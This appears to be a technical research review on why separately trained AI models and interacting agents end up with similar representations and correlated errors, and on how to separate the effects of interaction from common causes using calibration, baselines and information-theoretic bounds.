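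Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than the weak ones. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each picture and caption, they checked how many nearest neighbours, the items a model represents most similarly, the two had in common. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. They had first tried CKA, another measure of similarity, and found a very weak trend. They preferred comparing neighbours partly because the exact similarity of unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

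"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained models represent things alike. A model that has to solve many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world made up of separate events. Each kind of observation, such as images or words, records every event in its own one-to-one code. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network satisfies

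inner product of *a* and *b* = log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))] + constant

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together and P(*a*) P(*b*) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Recoding the events one-to-one leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a network that learns from images and one that learns from words arrive at the same inner products, up to the constant.

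Real observations do not correspond one-to-one with the world's events. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey a total solar eclipse and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Philosophical critics object to the conclusion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data, but points out that they cannot converge to the world's events, because those events are not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlation-based measures cannot determine what a representation is about.

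### How size inflates the scores

A more damaging criticism is that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

One reason is width, the number of values in each hidden state. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so each item has a large inner product with itself and a small one with everything else. The tables of inner products for any two very wide models therefore look alike, whatever the models have learned. For unrelated representations, CKA's chance level grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width and *n* the number of items. Width can also inflate CKA for representations that are genuinely similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that two representations with a true CKA of, say, 0.25 can approach a measured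 CKA of 1 as they get wider, if the number of items stays the same. The neighbour score has a chance level of *k*/(*n* − 1), which does not depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, it is just under 0.01.

Depth has a similar effect. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

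To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues keep the hidden states and break the pairing between items. In the test with pictures and captions, they match each picture with a random caption and compute the score again. They repeat this several hundred times, add the real score to the list, and take the value at the 95th percentile as a threshold, τ. If *s* is the real score and 1 is the highest possible, the calibrated score is

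max[(*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0]

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. When the reported score is the best match over all pairs of layers, the method applies the same shuffle to every layer, finds the best match again, and uses those maxima to set the threshold. The method needs many items, because with only four words, a sixth of the shuffles would reproduce a perfect match.

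Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
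| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. But calibration removed most of the growth in CKA with capability, which had been the evidence for global convergence. The growth in shared neighbours remained, but the distances between neighbours did not match. A version of CKA that responds only to very close items fell to about zero. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models increasingly share local neighbourhoods (which items are near each other) but not the distances within them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

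### How local is the agreement?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is a loose standard, because the closest match to a picture of a car in such a small collection may just be another vehicle. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both kinds of model still put cars with cars, but the vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, and the language model's might be a caption about the same make. They argue that the "local" agreement in the smaller collection was really agreement on broad categories. They also found that on tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models no longer follow the upward trend that Huh and colleagues reported.

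Models that take the same kind of input are far more alike. In the enlarged collections, pairs of these models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. When six language models were given the same detailed image captions, the distances between items within a category had almost the same order in each model, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These figures are more relevant to groups of language-model agents than the comparisons of pictures and text, and they suggest that agents on different models start out alike in much finer detail than those comparisons indicate.

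*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) also questions the word "local", but from the opposite direction. It points out that the mutual nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either of these two differences could therefore explain the contrast between the measures.

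To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, which connects all 1,024 items using 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. They then counted the links that two models' trees had in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with capability, much as it did for neighbours.

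They then gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour if its length differed between the models. On their moderately strict setting, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model counts for about 0.39 of a full match. This setting reduced the average calibrated score to 39 per cent of its original value for neighbours and 35 per cent for trees. On a setting ten times stricter, both fell below 6 per cent. Part of each drop was inevitable because the weighting can only lower a score. The scores' growth with model capability also flattened at both scales, which is more informative.

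These results support the Aristotelian claim that models share which items belong together much more than how far apart they are, and extend it from neighbourhoods to the way neighbourhoods connect. But the minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The correlation of 0.968 between tree scores and neighbour scores across model pairs is therefore unsurprising. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure and that others may behave differently.

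### A common world, common data or a common design

Huh and colleagues argue that separately trained models represent things alike mainly because they all learn about the same world. But language models also share the transformer architecture, the task of predicting the next token, and much of their training text. Any of these could make their representations alike.

Architecture alone can produce high similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.612, but untrained versions with random weights scored 0.864. The scores are uncalibrated, so width may account for part of this, but neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435). Random networks probably pass on some of the similarity already present in the wording of the problems. We cannot find what the models learned by subtracting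 the untrained score from the trained one, because training may replace one kind of similarity with another. Among base models (those without training to follow instructions), CKA was also higher on the hardest problems than on the easiest (0.962 against 0.827), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become alike by representing the world accurately.

The most direct evidence about the role of data comes from *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025). They trained pairs of small networks and varied how much training data each pair shared, from none to all, while keeping the architecture, task and amount of data the same. For language models, they split a collection of Shakespeare or simple children's stories into 80 blocks and assigned blocks to each model. CKA rose steadily with the overlap, both on text like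 the training data and on unfamiliar text. The inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe cannot explain this rise, because the width and depth of the networks stayed the same.

Li and colleagues also varied the task. Two image classifiers saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit. The more the labels had in common, the higher the CKA between the classifiers. The networks in all these experiments were small, so the size of the effects may not carry over to commercial models.

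The order of training also affects how similar models become. *Unraveling Syntax* compared small models that learned a whole artificial grammar from the start with models that learned part of it first. The total amount of training was the same, but the models that started with part of the grammar ended up more similar to one another.

The effect of a common world is harder to isolate, because models that share no training text may still learn from texts about the same things. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, two models with no shared blocks could still both be learning from Shakespeare. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) makes a stricter comparison between models of the same architecture, each trained on a single language with separate texts and a separate vocabulary. Shared documents could not explain a similarity between these models, but their shared architecture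 still could, and so could the fact that people everywhere write about food, weather and families. Huh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an encoder trained on one language, such as English, worked with a decoder trained on another, such as French.

Overlapping data and tasks are therefore the causes of similarity with the best experimental support, though architecture can produce much of it without any learning. The best evidence that models become similar because they represent the same world is the agreement between their representations of pictures and captions, but this agreement is coarse, and Koepke and colleagues would expect that much from overlapping internet data. Under any of these explanations, the agents in a group share a cause of similarity that was at work before they exchanged any messages.

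### What to compare interacting agents with

*Lost but not erased* (2026) shows how to set a baseline for similarity between models. It tested whether speech models that learned one language and then switched to another, as an adopted child might, kept traces of the first. Pairs of models that had learned different languages and shared no training data provided the minimum for comparison, and pairs that had learned the same language from different random starting weights provided the maximum. A switched model's similarity to models of its first language counted as a trace only if it exceeded the minimum.

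The baseline for measuring similarity between interacting agents has to come from models that never interacted. It will usually be well above zero, and it can be as high as the scale allows for copies of one model. Before any further training, two copies given the same text have a CKA and a neighbour overlap of 1, apart from rounding. Further training makes their representations less similar. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B with the original and found that the distance depended on the training text and on which parts of speech the training targeted.

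Two copies of a model that read the same text are already as similar as they can be, so conversing cannot make them more alike. If the copies have different instructions, they start out less similar and may become more so during a conversation, as the shared transcript takes up more of both contexts. Their similarity might rise just as much if they both read a transcript that neither had written.

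To measure how much similarity comes from interaction, a researcher needs a baseline set of runs with the same models and the same inputs but no messages. Shuffling the original runs is not enough, because it also removes the effects of common causes. Suppose a researcher runs two planners 300 times, with a different storm report each time, and compares their hidden states across the runs. Shuffling pairs one planner's state after a flood report with the other's state after an ice storm report. The correctly paired states will score above chance even if the planners never communicate, because both read the same report in each run. The researcher can attribute to interaction only the similarity that exceeds what the runs without messages show.

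## Why agents give matching answers without any contact

Two agents can agree far more often than chance without either having read a word the other wrote. Suppose an operator asks them 200 yes-or-no questions about storm repairs. On half of the questions, the text that both models learned from framed the matter in a way that favours "yes". Each agent says yes with probability 0.9 if that framing is present and 0.1 if it is absent, and each makes its own random draw. On average, the answers come out like this:

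| | Both yes | Only the first yes | Only the second yes | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing present (100 questions) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Framing absent (100 questions) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All 200 questions | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

The agents agree on 164 of the 200 questions, or 82 per cent. The probability that both say yes is 0.41, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if their answers were independent. Dividing the difference of 0.16 by the variance of each answer, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.64. Knowing the first agent's answer reduces the uncertainty about the second's from one bit to 0.68 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.32 bits.

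When the framing is present, the second agent says yes on 81 of the 90 questions where the first says yes, and on 9 of the 10 where the first says no. Both proportions are 90 per cent, so the first agent's answer doesn't help predict the second's, and the correlation and mutual information are zero. The same holds where the framing is absent. The agents still agree 82 per cent of the time in each row, so holding the framing fixed removes the correlation without changing the rate of agreement.

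Observers rarely have a list of the framings a model has absorbed, but they can ask the same question many times, which holds constant everything tied to that question. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models before any agents communicated. The questions were 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. Across the problems, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of answers from different models at 0.591. After the average error for each problem and run was subtracted, the correlations between teammates' errors were only −0.010 to 0.032, so the agents missed the same problems in the same direction but were otherwise nearly independent.

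If *N* answers have errors that correlate at *ρ*, they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At 0.906, thirty copies of a model are worth 1.10. Averaging the answers of thirty agents did in fact reduce the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. The problem is milder with different models but does not go away. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models used as judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes.

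Fortuna and Bertalanič note that similar training text, how the problems were constructed and mistakes in the answer key could all produce the pattern. They checked the key and flagged 5.5 per cent of the problems, but dropping those changed the average errors only slightly. Holding the question constant removes the effect of these causes but doesn't show which of them produced the pattern.

### The right answer as a common cause

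If we replace "framing present" in the table with "the correct answer is yes", every number stays the same. Two agents that are each right nine times in ten, and make errors independently, will agree 82 per cent of the time. Their answers will share 0.32 bits of information because both depend on the correct answer.

One way to allow for this is error consistency, a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take as their starting point:

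(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, two models with 90 per cent accuracy would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of questions. If they agree on 91 per cent, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

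Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace (349 models) and Helm (71 models). The wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time on HuggingFace and 60 per cent on Helm, compared with 12.7 and 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most of the models' architectures are public, a shared developer was associated with a rise of 6.6 percentage points in agreement, and a shared base architecture with a rise of 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors.

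However, random choice is a weak baseline, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 80 per cent of mistaken answers and the others 10 per cent each, two independent models that both answer wrongly will match 66 per cent of the time, more than the average on Helm. Some tests seem to contain many such options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

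Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter test. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate a baseline for how often wrong answers to a question coincide. They also measured how well the two models' replies to unrelated prompts compress together, which indicates how many patterns of wording and structure they share. Pairs whose replies had less in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten groups of benchmarks, after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest (average partial correlation −0.22). Because the baseline includes any misconception that all 38 models learned, this method can identify pairs that are unusually alike but provides little information about how alike the whole population is.

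The right answer can also inflate a correlation between errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Spiro suspected that the models had seen some of the outcomes in training, and removed the 27 per cent of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The average correlation changed only from 0.77 to 0.78.

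Part of this correlation arises simply because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answer "50 per cent" have perfectly correlated errors, because both are 0.5 too high when an event fails to happen and 0.5 too low when it happens. Calculating the correlation separately for events that did and did not happen would remove this effect. Spiro suggested overlapping training data, similar preference tuning and similar architecture as reasons for the rest, but did not separate their effects.

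### Questions with many good answers

When a question has no single right answer, correctness can't explain why models agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and sampled 50 replies to each request from each model. They measured similarity in meaning by converting the replies to vectors with an embedding model and taking the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page.

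As a reference for the similarity scale, Jiang and colleagues used replies to different requests, which score 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison reveals little about convergence, since any two replies to the same request share a topic and a format. They compared replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs passed the 0.8 mark that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence. The original pairs still passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

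Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody had measured how much people's replies would vary. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) has since compared 23 models with human writers in 13 languages. The models' replies were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. Repeated replies from one model were more alike (average similarity 0.857) than replies from different models (0.750).

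Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoids embeddings by asking for one word and counting exact matches. Each of 105 models answered 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers about trees. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. In older surveys of American students, only 31 per cent named oak first, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked people to list as many examples as they could, but the gaps are large.

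### Causes that come from training

A developer usually trains a base model to predict text, fine-tunes it on example answers, and then tunes it further on judgements about which answers are better. Each step can make separate models alike.

The direct way to test whether shared training data produces matching answers is to train models on texts that overlap to different degrees, as in the experiments with Shakespeare and children's stories. With finished commercial models, researchers can only compare answers with what is common in text. Parikh calculated that if models picked words in proportion to their general frequency, the most common answer would make up 12 per cent of answers on average, but it made up 63 per cent. Frequency alone therefore does not explain the choices, though the contexts in which words appear may.

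Training on the same data can correlate models' errors even when their algorithms differ. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same records of Californian house prices. All the models' errors correlated positively, most strongly between similar algorithms.

**Preference tuning.** Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can see when the answers converge. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared such copies from two open model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. Replies were already very similar after fine-tuning on example answers, and preference tuning made them only slightly more so. Parikh found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Its answers matched the most common answer of the 105 models 23 per cent of the time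 before fine-tuning, 54 per cent after fine-tuning and 58 per cent after preference tuning.

Part of the jump from 23 to 54 per cent comes from learning to answer at all, since base models only continue text. In the open models studied, fine-tuning seems mostly to have strengthened preferences that were already there. When Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to the leading candidates, the most common answer ranked first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance. Fortier and colleagues tried to create a new favourite by adding the metaphor "time is a sandwich" to a small fine-tuning set. One copy had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river. The model needed five to seven copies to learn the new metaphor.

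**Training on another model's outputs.** Jiang and colleagues mention that this kind of training could have caused the similarity they found, but they could not check because the developers keep their training data private. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a base model on another model's answers and a second copy on human answers to the same questions, then comparing how closely each copy resembles the model that supplied the answers. Where training data are public, researchers can also search them for a distinctive answer that a model gives. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model never picked "serendipity" in 199 tries, but the fine-tuned version picked it in 27 of 198. Parikh found the word in 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and a simulated random-word tool in those examples returned it more often than any other word. These results suggest that the fine-tuning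 data may have led the model to pick the word, though a smaller OLMo model never picked it at any stage of training.

**A common base model.** Researchers can compare models that share a base but received different training afterwards. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared the questions on which such models give in to a user who is wrong. A model's own earlier checkpoint predicted most of these questions, while another model from the same base predicted far fewer. Two DeepSeek models that Parikh tested also share a base, yet their most frequent answers differ in 40 of 96 categories. Counting shared parameters can't replace such comparisons, because in the language experiments of *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), models that kept 99.92 per cent of their base model's parameters failed together about as much as models whose parameters had all changed in training.

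Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between these errors, the rate at which both accept the same one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

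With *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.36, the rate of shared mistakes is 0.04 + 0.058, or nearly 10 per cent. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces it only to about 8 per cent, because the first term does not change. Gorbett and colleagues found such a fall in correlation when they paired models across families and read their judgements from hidden states with one type of probe. The rate of shared mistakes dropped from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

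### Causes that come from the test

A shared system prompt that changes from run to run can make separate agents' answers correlate. Fortuna and Bertalanič used two versions of their prompts, and in one model teammates' errors correlated at up to 0.65 before the analysis also controlled for the run. Researchers can record the prompt and compare only runs that used the same one, or give each agent an independently chosen wording. Wording matters even for simple requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors with prompts that encouraged originality, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the replies they could classify.

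A **random seed** is the number from which the decoder generates its random draws. Two copies of a model with the same prompt and seed will give the same answer, barring differences in rounding. A shared seed can also link answers to different questions, because a random number that favours "B" at some step favours it in every question the model answers at that step.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together when it takes the same test repeatedly. He found none in twelve sets of runs with a separate seed for every answer, although his method could have missed small groups. Groups appeared when all the questions in one pass through the test shared a seed or shared worked examples in the prompt. One model was copying the answer letters from the examples. The remedy is to give every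 answer its own seed.

**The answer format.** Ali gave 500 multiple-choice questions to 24 models, four times each, moving the options so that the correct answer appeared once at every letter. Apart from the models' general skill, the strongest pattern in their errors depended on the letter of the correct answer and hardly at all on the question. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, contributed heavily to this pattern. With the options in their original order, it answered "A" 81 per cent of the time, so it would usually seem to know the answer when "A" was correct.

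To remove this effect, Ali counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer in all four positions where it could appear. A model guessing from a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. The remaining pattern was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when he removed one model from each of two pairs of near-duplicates, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

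The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also lead a model to repeat the same answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed graduate-level science questions that GPT-4.1 had answered 50 times each. On 77 per cent of the questions, at least 80 per cent of its answers were the same, but the most common answer was wrong on nearly half of those questions. Shuffling the options showed that some of this consistency came from their position.

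Even a length limit can change the most common answer. When Parikh asked for a painter in one word, 59 per cent of the replies were "Picasso", but without the limit the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh.

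## Telling the effects of interaction from common causes

After two planners exchange messages, their hidden states may be similar because of what the planners already had in common or because of what the conversation added. Mutual information between the hidden states cannot distinguish these causes, as Berg, Schneider and Bailey warn in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026). If the planners communicate only in text, however, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how much the conversation could have added.

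### What a text-only conversation can create

Let *X* be the first planner's private prompt, *Y* the second planner's, and *T* the transcript. Each message depends only on the sender's prompt, the transcript so far and the random draws of the sender's own decoder. For a conversation of four messages that the first planner opens, the probability of a particular transcript *t* is

p(*t* | *x*, *y*) = p(*m*₁ | *x*) × p(*m*₂ | *y*, *m*₁) × p(*m*₃ | *x*, *m*₁, *m*₂) × p(*m*₄ | *y*, *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃)

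The factors for the first planner's messages contain *x* but not *y*, and those for the second planner's messages contain *y* but not *x*. Multiplying each planner's factors together gives two functions, *f* and *g*, so that

p(*x*, *y*, *t*) = p(*x*, *y*) *f*(*x*, *t*) *g*(*y*, *t*)

In *Trading information complexity for error II* (2018), Yaqiao Li proves this for conversations of any length and credits the result to earlier work by Bar-Yossef and colleagues. The result is known as the rectangle property in communication complexity, the study of how much two parties must communicate to compute something that depends on both their inputs.

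If the prompts are independent, p(*x*, *y*) also splits into a factor for *x* and a factor for *y*. The prompts then remain independent given the transcript, so someone who has read it learns nothing about one prompt from seeing the other.

Related prompts need one more step. The first message depends on *X* and on private randomness, so anyone who already knows *X* learns nothing more about *Y* from it. Therefore

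I(*X*;*Y*) = I(*X*,*M*₁;*Y*) = I(*M*₁;*Y*) + I(*X*;*Y*|*M*₁)

where I(*X*;*Y*|*M*₁) is the mutual information that remains between the prompts once the message is known. Since I(*M*₁;*Y*) can't be negative, the message either lowers the dependence between the prompts or leaves it unchanged. The same argument applies to the reply, with the planners' roles exchanged, and to every later message, so

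I(*X*;*Y*|*T*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*)

Suppose each planner's prompt contains a forecast of where the storm will hit, east or west, and the two forecasts match nine times in ten. The prompts then share about 0.53 bits of information. If the first planner announces its forecast, the second prompt adds no information about the first, so the dependence given the transcript is zero. If they discuss only the crews' lunch breaks, the dependence stays at 0.53 bits, and no conversation can raise it above that.

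The mutual information between the two agents' hidden states, given the transcript, is also at most I(*X*;*Y*). An agent's hidden state and any private reasoning it has written depend only on its prompt, the transcript and its own random draws. The two agents' draws are independent, so counting them as part of each agent's private information adds no dependence, and computing on each agent's private information separately cannot create any.

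The states can depend on each other much more if we don't condition on the transcript. Suppose the first planner picks north to south or south to north at random and the second adopts its choice. Across many runs, one planner's state gives one bit of information about the other's. The conversation created this dependence, but the dependence given the transcript is zero because the transcript already contains the order. In general, the dependence between the two states is at most the uncertainty about the transcript plus the dependence between the prompts.

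Researchers in communication complexity often express the bound with two costs. The external information cost is what an outsider learns about both inputs from the transcript, and the internal cost is what the parties learn about each other's inputs. Li notes that the external cost is always at least as large as the internal cost, and *Information Equals Amortized Communication* (2011) adds that the two are equal when the inputs are independent. The gap between them is I(*X*;*Y*) − I(*X*;*Y*|*T*). If two agents hold the same random bit and one announces it, the outsider learns one bit and the agents learn nothing new about each other's inputs.

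### Secrets agreed in public

Cryptographers have studied the same limit because it determines when two people can agree on a secret while an enemy listens. *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information* (Maurer, 1993) considers two parties who start with related data but no shared key and can talk only over a public channel. According to *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2017), that paper and one by Ahlswede and Csiszár from the same year showed that, if the data come from many independent draws, the longest key the parties can establish equals the mutual information between their data. Two parties with unrelated data can't establish any key.

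Romashchenko and Zimand give an example in which Alice knows a line and Bob knows a point on it. In ordinary numbers, the line might have slope 2 and intercept 3, and the point might be (4, 11). Alice announces the slope. Bob calculates 11 − 2 × 4 = 3, so both know the intercept and can use it as their key. The original example uses arithmetic on a finite set of values, so an eavesdropper who has heard the slope still finds every intercept equally likely.

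The conversation let both parties name the intercept, which Bob could not do before, but it did not increase what the line and the point had in common. Romashchenko and Zimand report that, in general, two parties cannot extract the information they share by computation alone, but can if they are allowed to talk. A simple probe could therefore find the same value in both agents' hidden states after a conversation and in neither beforehand, even though the conversation added no dependence beyond the transcript.

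The bound concerns what the transcript determines in principle, which may be infeasible to compute. With ordinary public-key encryption, for example, two computers that start from unrelated random numbers agree on a key over an open line. Their messages completely determine the key, but calculating it from them would take too long to be practical. Researchers who use a limited model to estimate what a transcript reveals face a milder version of this problem, because anything the model fails to extract will look like dependence that did not come from the transcript.

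### When the dependence exceeds the bound

If a careful estimate of the dependence between agents exceeds what the known overlap between their prompts allows, the agents have some other link or common cause. Their prompts may be more closely related than the researcher thought, their decoders may share a random seed, or they may read a store or use a latent channel that is missing from the transcript. Shared weights alone do not push the dependence above that limit, because they are the same in every run. But if a researcher pools runs from several models, the choice of model varies and becomes another input that both agents share.

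A moderator can also break the bound. Suppose the planners hold independent forecasts, and a moderator program that has read both prompts posts "your forecasts differ". Each planner can now infer the other's forecast from its own, so the dependence given the transcript rises from zero to one bit. The derivation fails because this message depends on both prompts at once. Researchers can accidentally produce the same effect if they keep only the runs in which the planners' private final answers agree.

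For larger groups, *Tight Bounds for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2011) proves a corresponding factorisation with one factor per agent. It holds even if agents send each other private messages, provided the record includes them all. However, the limit on a single pair does not apply in larger groups, because a third planner that is told in its own prompt whether the other two forecasts differ can act as the moderator. No message can raise the group's total correlation, which is the sum of the uncertainties about each agent's private information minus the uncertainty about all of it together.

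The bound limits how much the agents' states depend on each other, but not how much information they jointly carry about something else. The two agents with independent bits have no mutual information, yet together they determine whether the bits differ. Finding no dependence beyond the transcript is therefore no evidence that a group lacks synergy. Given the transcript, if the agents' states are independent, then together they carry at least as much information about any target as the sum of what each carries alone.

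### Synchrony between human brains

Neuroscientists face a similar problem in hyperscanning, which means recording the brains of several people at once. Many hyperscanning studies report that brain activity becomes synchronised between people who interact. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, illustrates four ways synchrony can arise with the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens described in 1665. Huygens saw two clocks on a common support come to swing in exact opposition, because each slightly moved the support and so nudged the other. Synchrony can also arise when one clock drives another without being affected in return, when an outside force drives both, or when two unconnected clocks keep in step for a while because they run at the same rate.

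To see how often common causes produce false signs of interaction in the usual measures, Burgess took electrical brain recordings (EEG) from ten people who had looked at photographs of faces separately and at different times. He combined them into all 45 possible pairs and analysed each pair as if the two people had been recorded together. A standard measure, the phase-locking value, showed many significant increases in synchrony after the faces appeared, even though the people had not interacted. Their brain rhythms had changed in similar ways in response to similar pictures. Stricter significance tests would not have helped, because the similarities were real.

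The phase-locking value measures how constant the phase difference between two rhythms stays, so two regular rhythms of the same frequency score highly without any contact. Burgess recommends a circular correlation, which measures whether one rhythm runs ahead of its expected course when the other does. In simulations where two signals influenced each other without delay, the strength of the coupling explained 99 per cent of the variation in the circular correlation and 16 per cent of the variation in the phase-locking value. With a delay of a tenth of a second, the figure for the circular correlation fell to 63 per cent. There were also a few false links in the circular correlation results between the people who had never met. The measure reduces the problem of similar rhythms, but a shared stimulus can still push both people's rhythms off course at the same moment.

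For language-model agents, the equivalent is to subtract each agent's average state for the scenario and test whether the remaining deviations are correlated. *Environmental effects on inter-brain coupling*, a systematic review, mentions a similar approach using residual signals. It also lists causes that a researcher might overlook. Two people may both count silently or rehearse the same material, and their breathing or heartbeats may synchronize and affect the recordings. Two agents that both begin by listing the town's hospitals would produce the same kind of false sign of interaction, even if their prompts didn't include that instruction.

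Another remedy, which *What binds us?* recommends, is to compare two conditions that differ only in whether the participants engage with each other. Burgess considers this the best design but says it is difficult to achieve. People who talk also move, look at each other and hear two voices. Experimenters can match conditions much more closely for agents, since they control every token of the agents' input.

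Even a well-controlled difference can be interpreted in more than one way. *A practical guide to EEG hyperscanning in joint action research* describes a central debate over whether shared sensory information fully explains the coupling between brains or whether the coupling can reflect higher-level processes. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* considers mutual prediction theory one of the clearest interpretations. In this theory, each person uses overlapping brain systems to perform their own actions and predict their partner's, so both sets of actions shape activity in both brains. On this account, interaction produces synchrony even though neither brain holds a representation that belongs to the pair. Similarly, a language-model agent uses one network to write its own messages and process its partner's.

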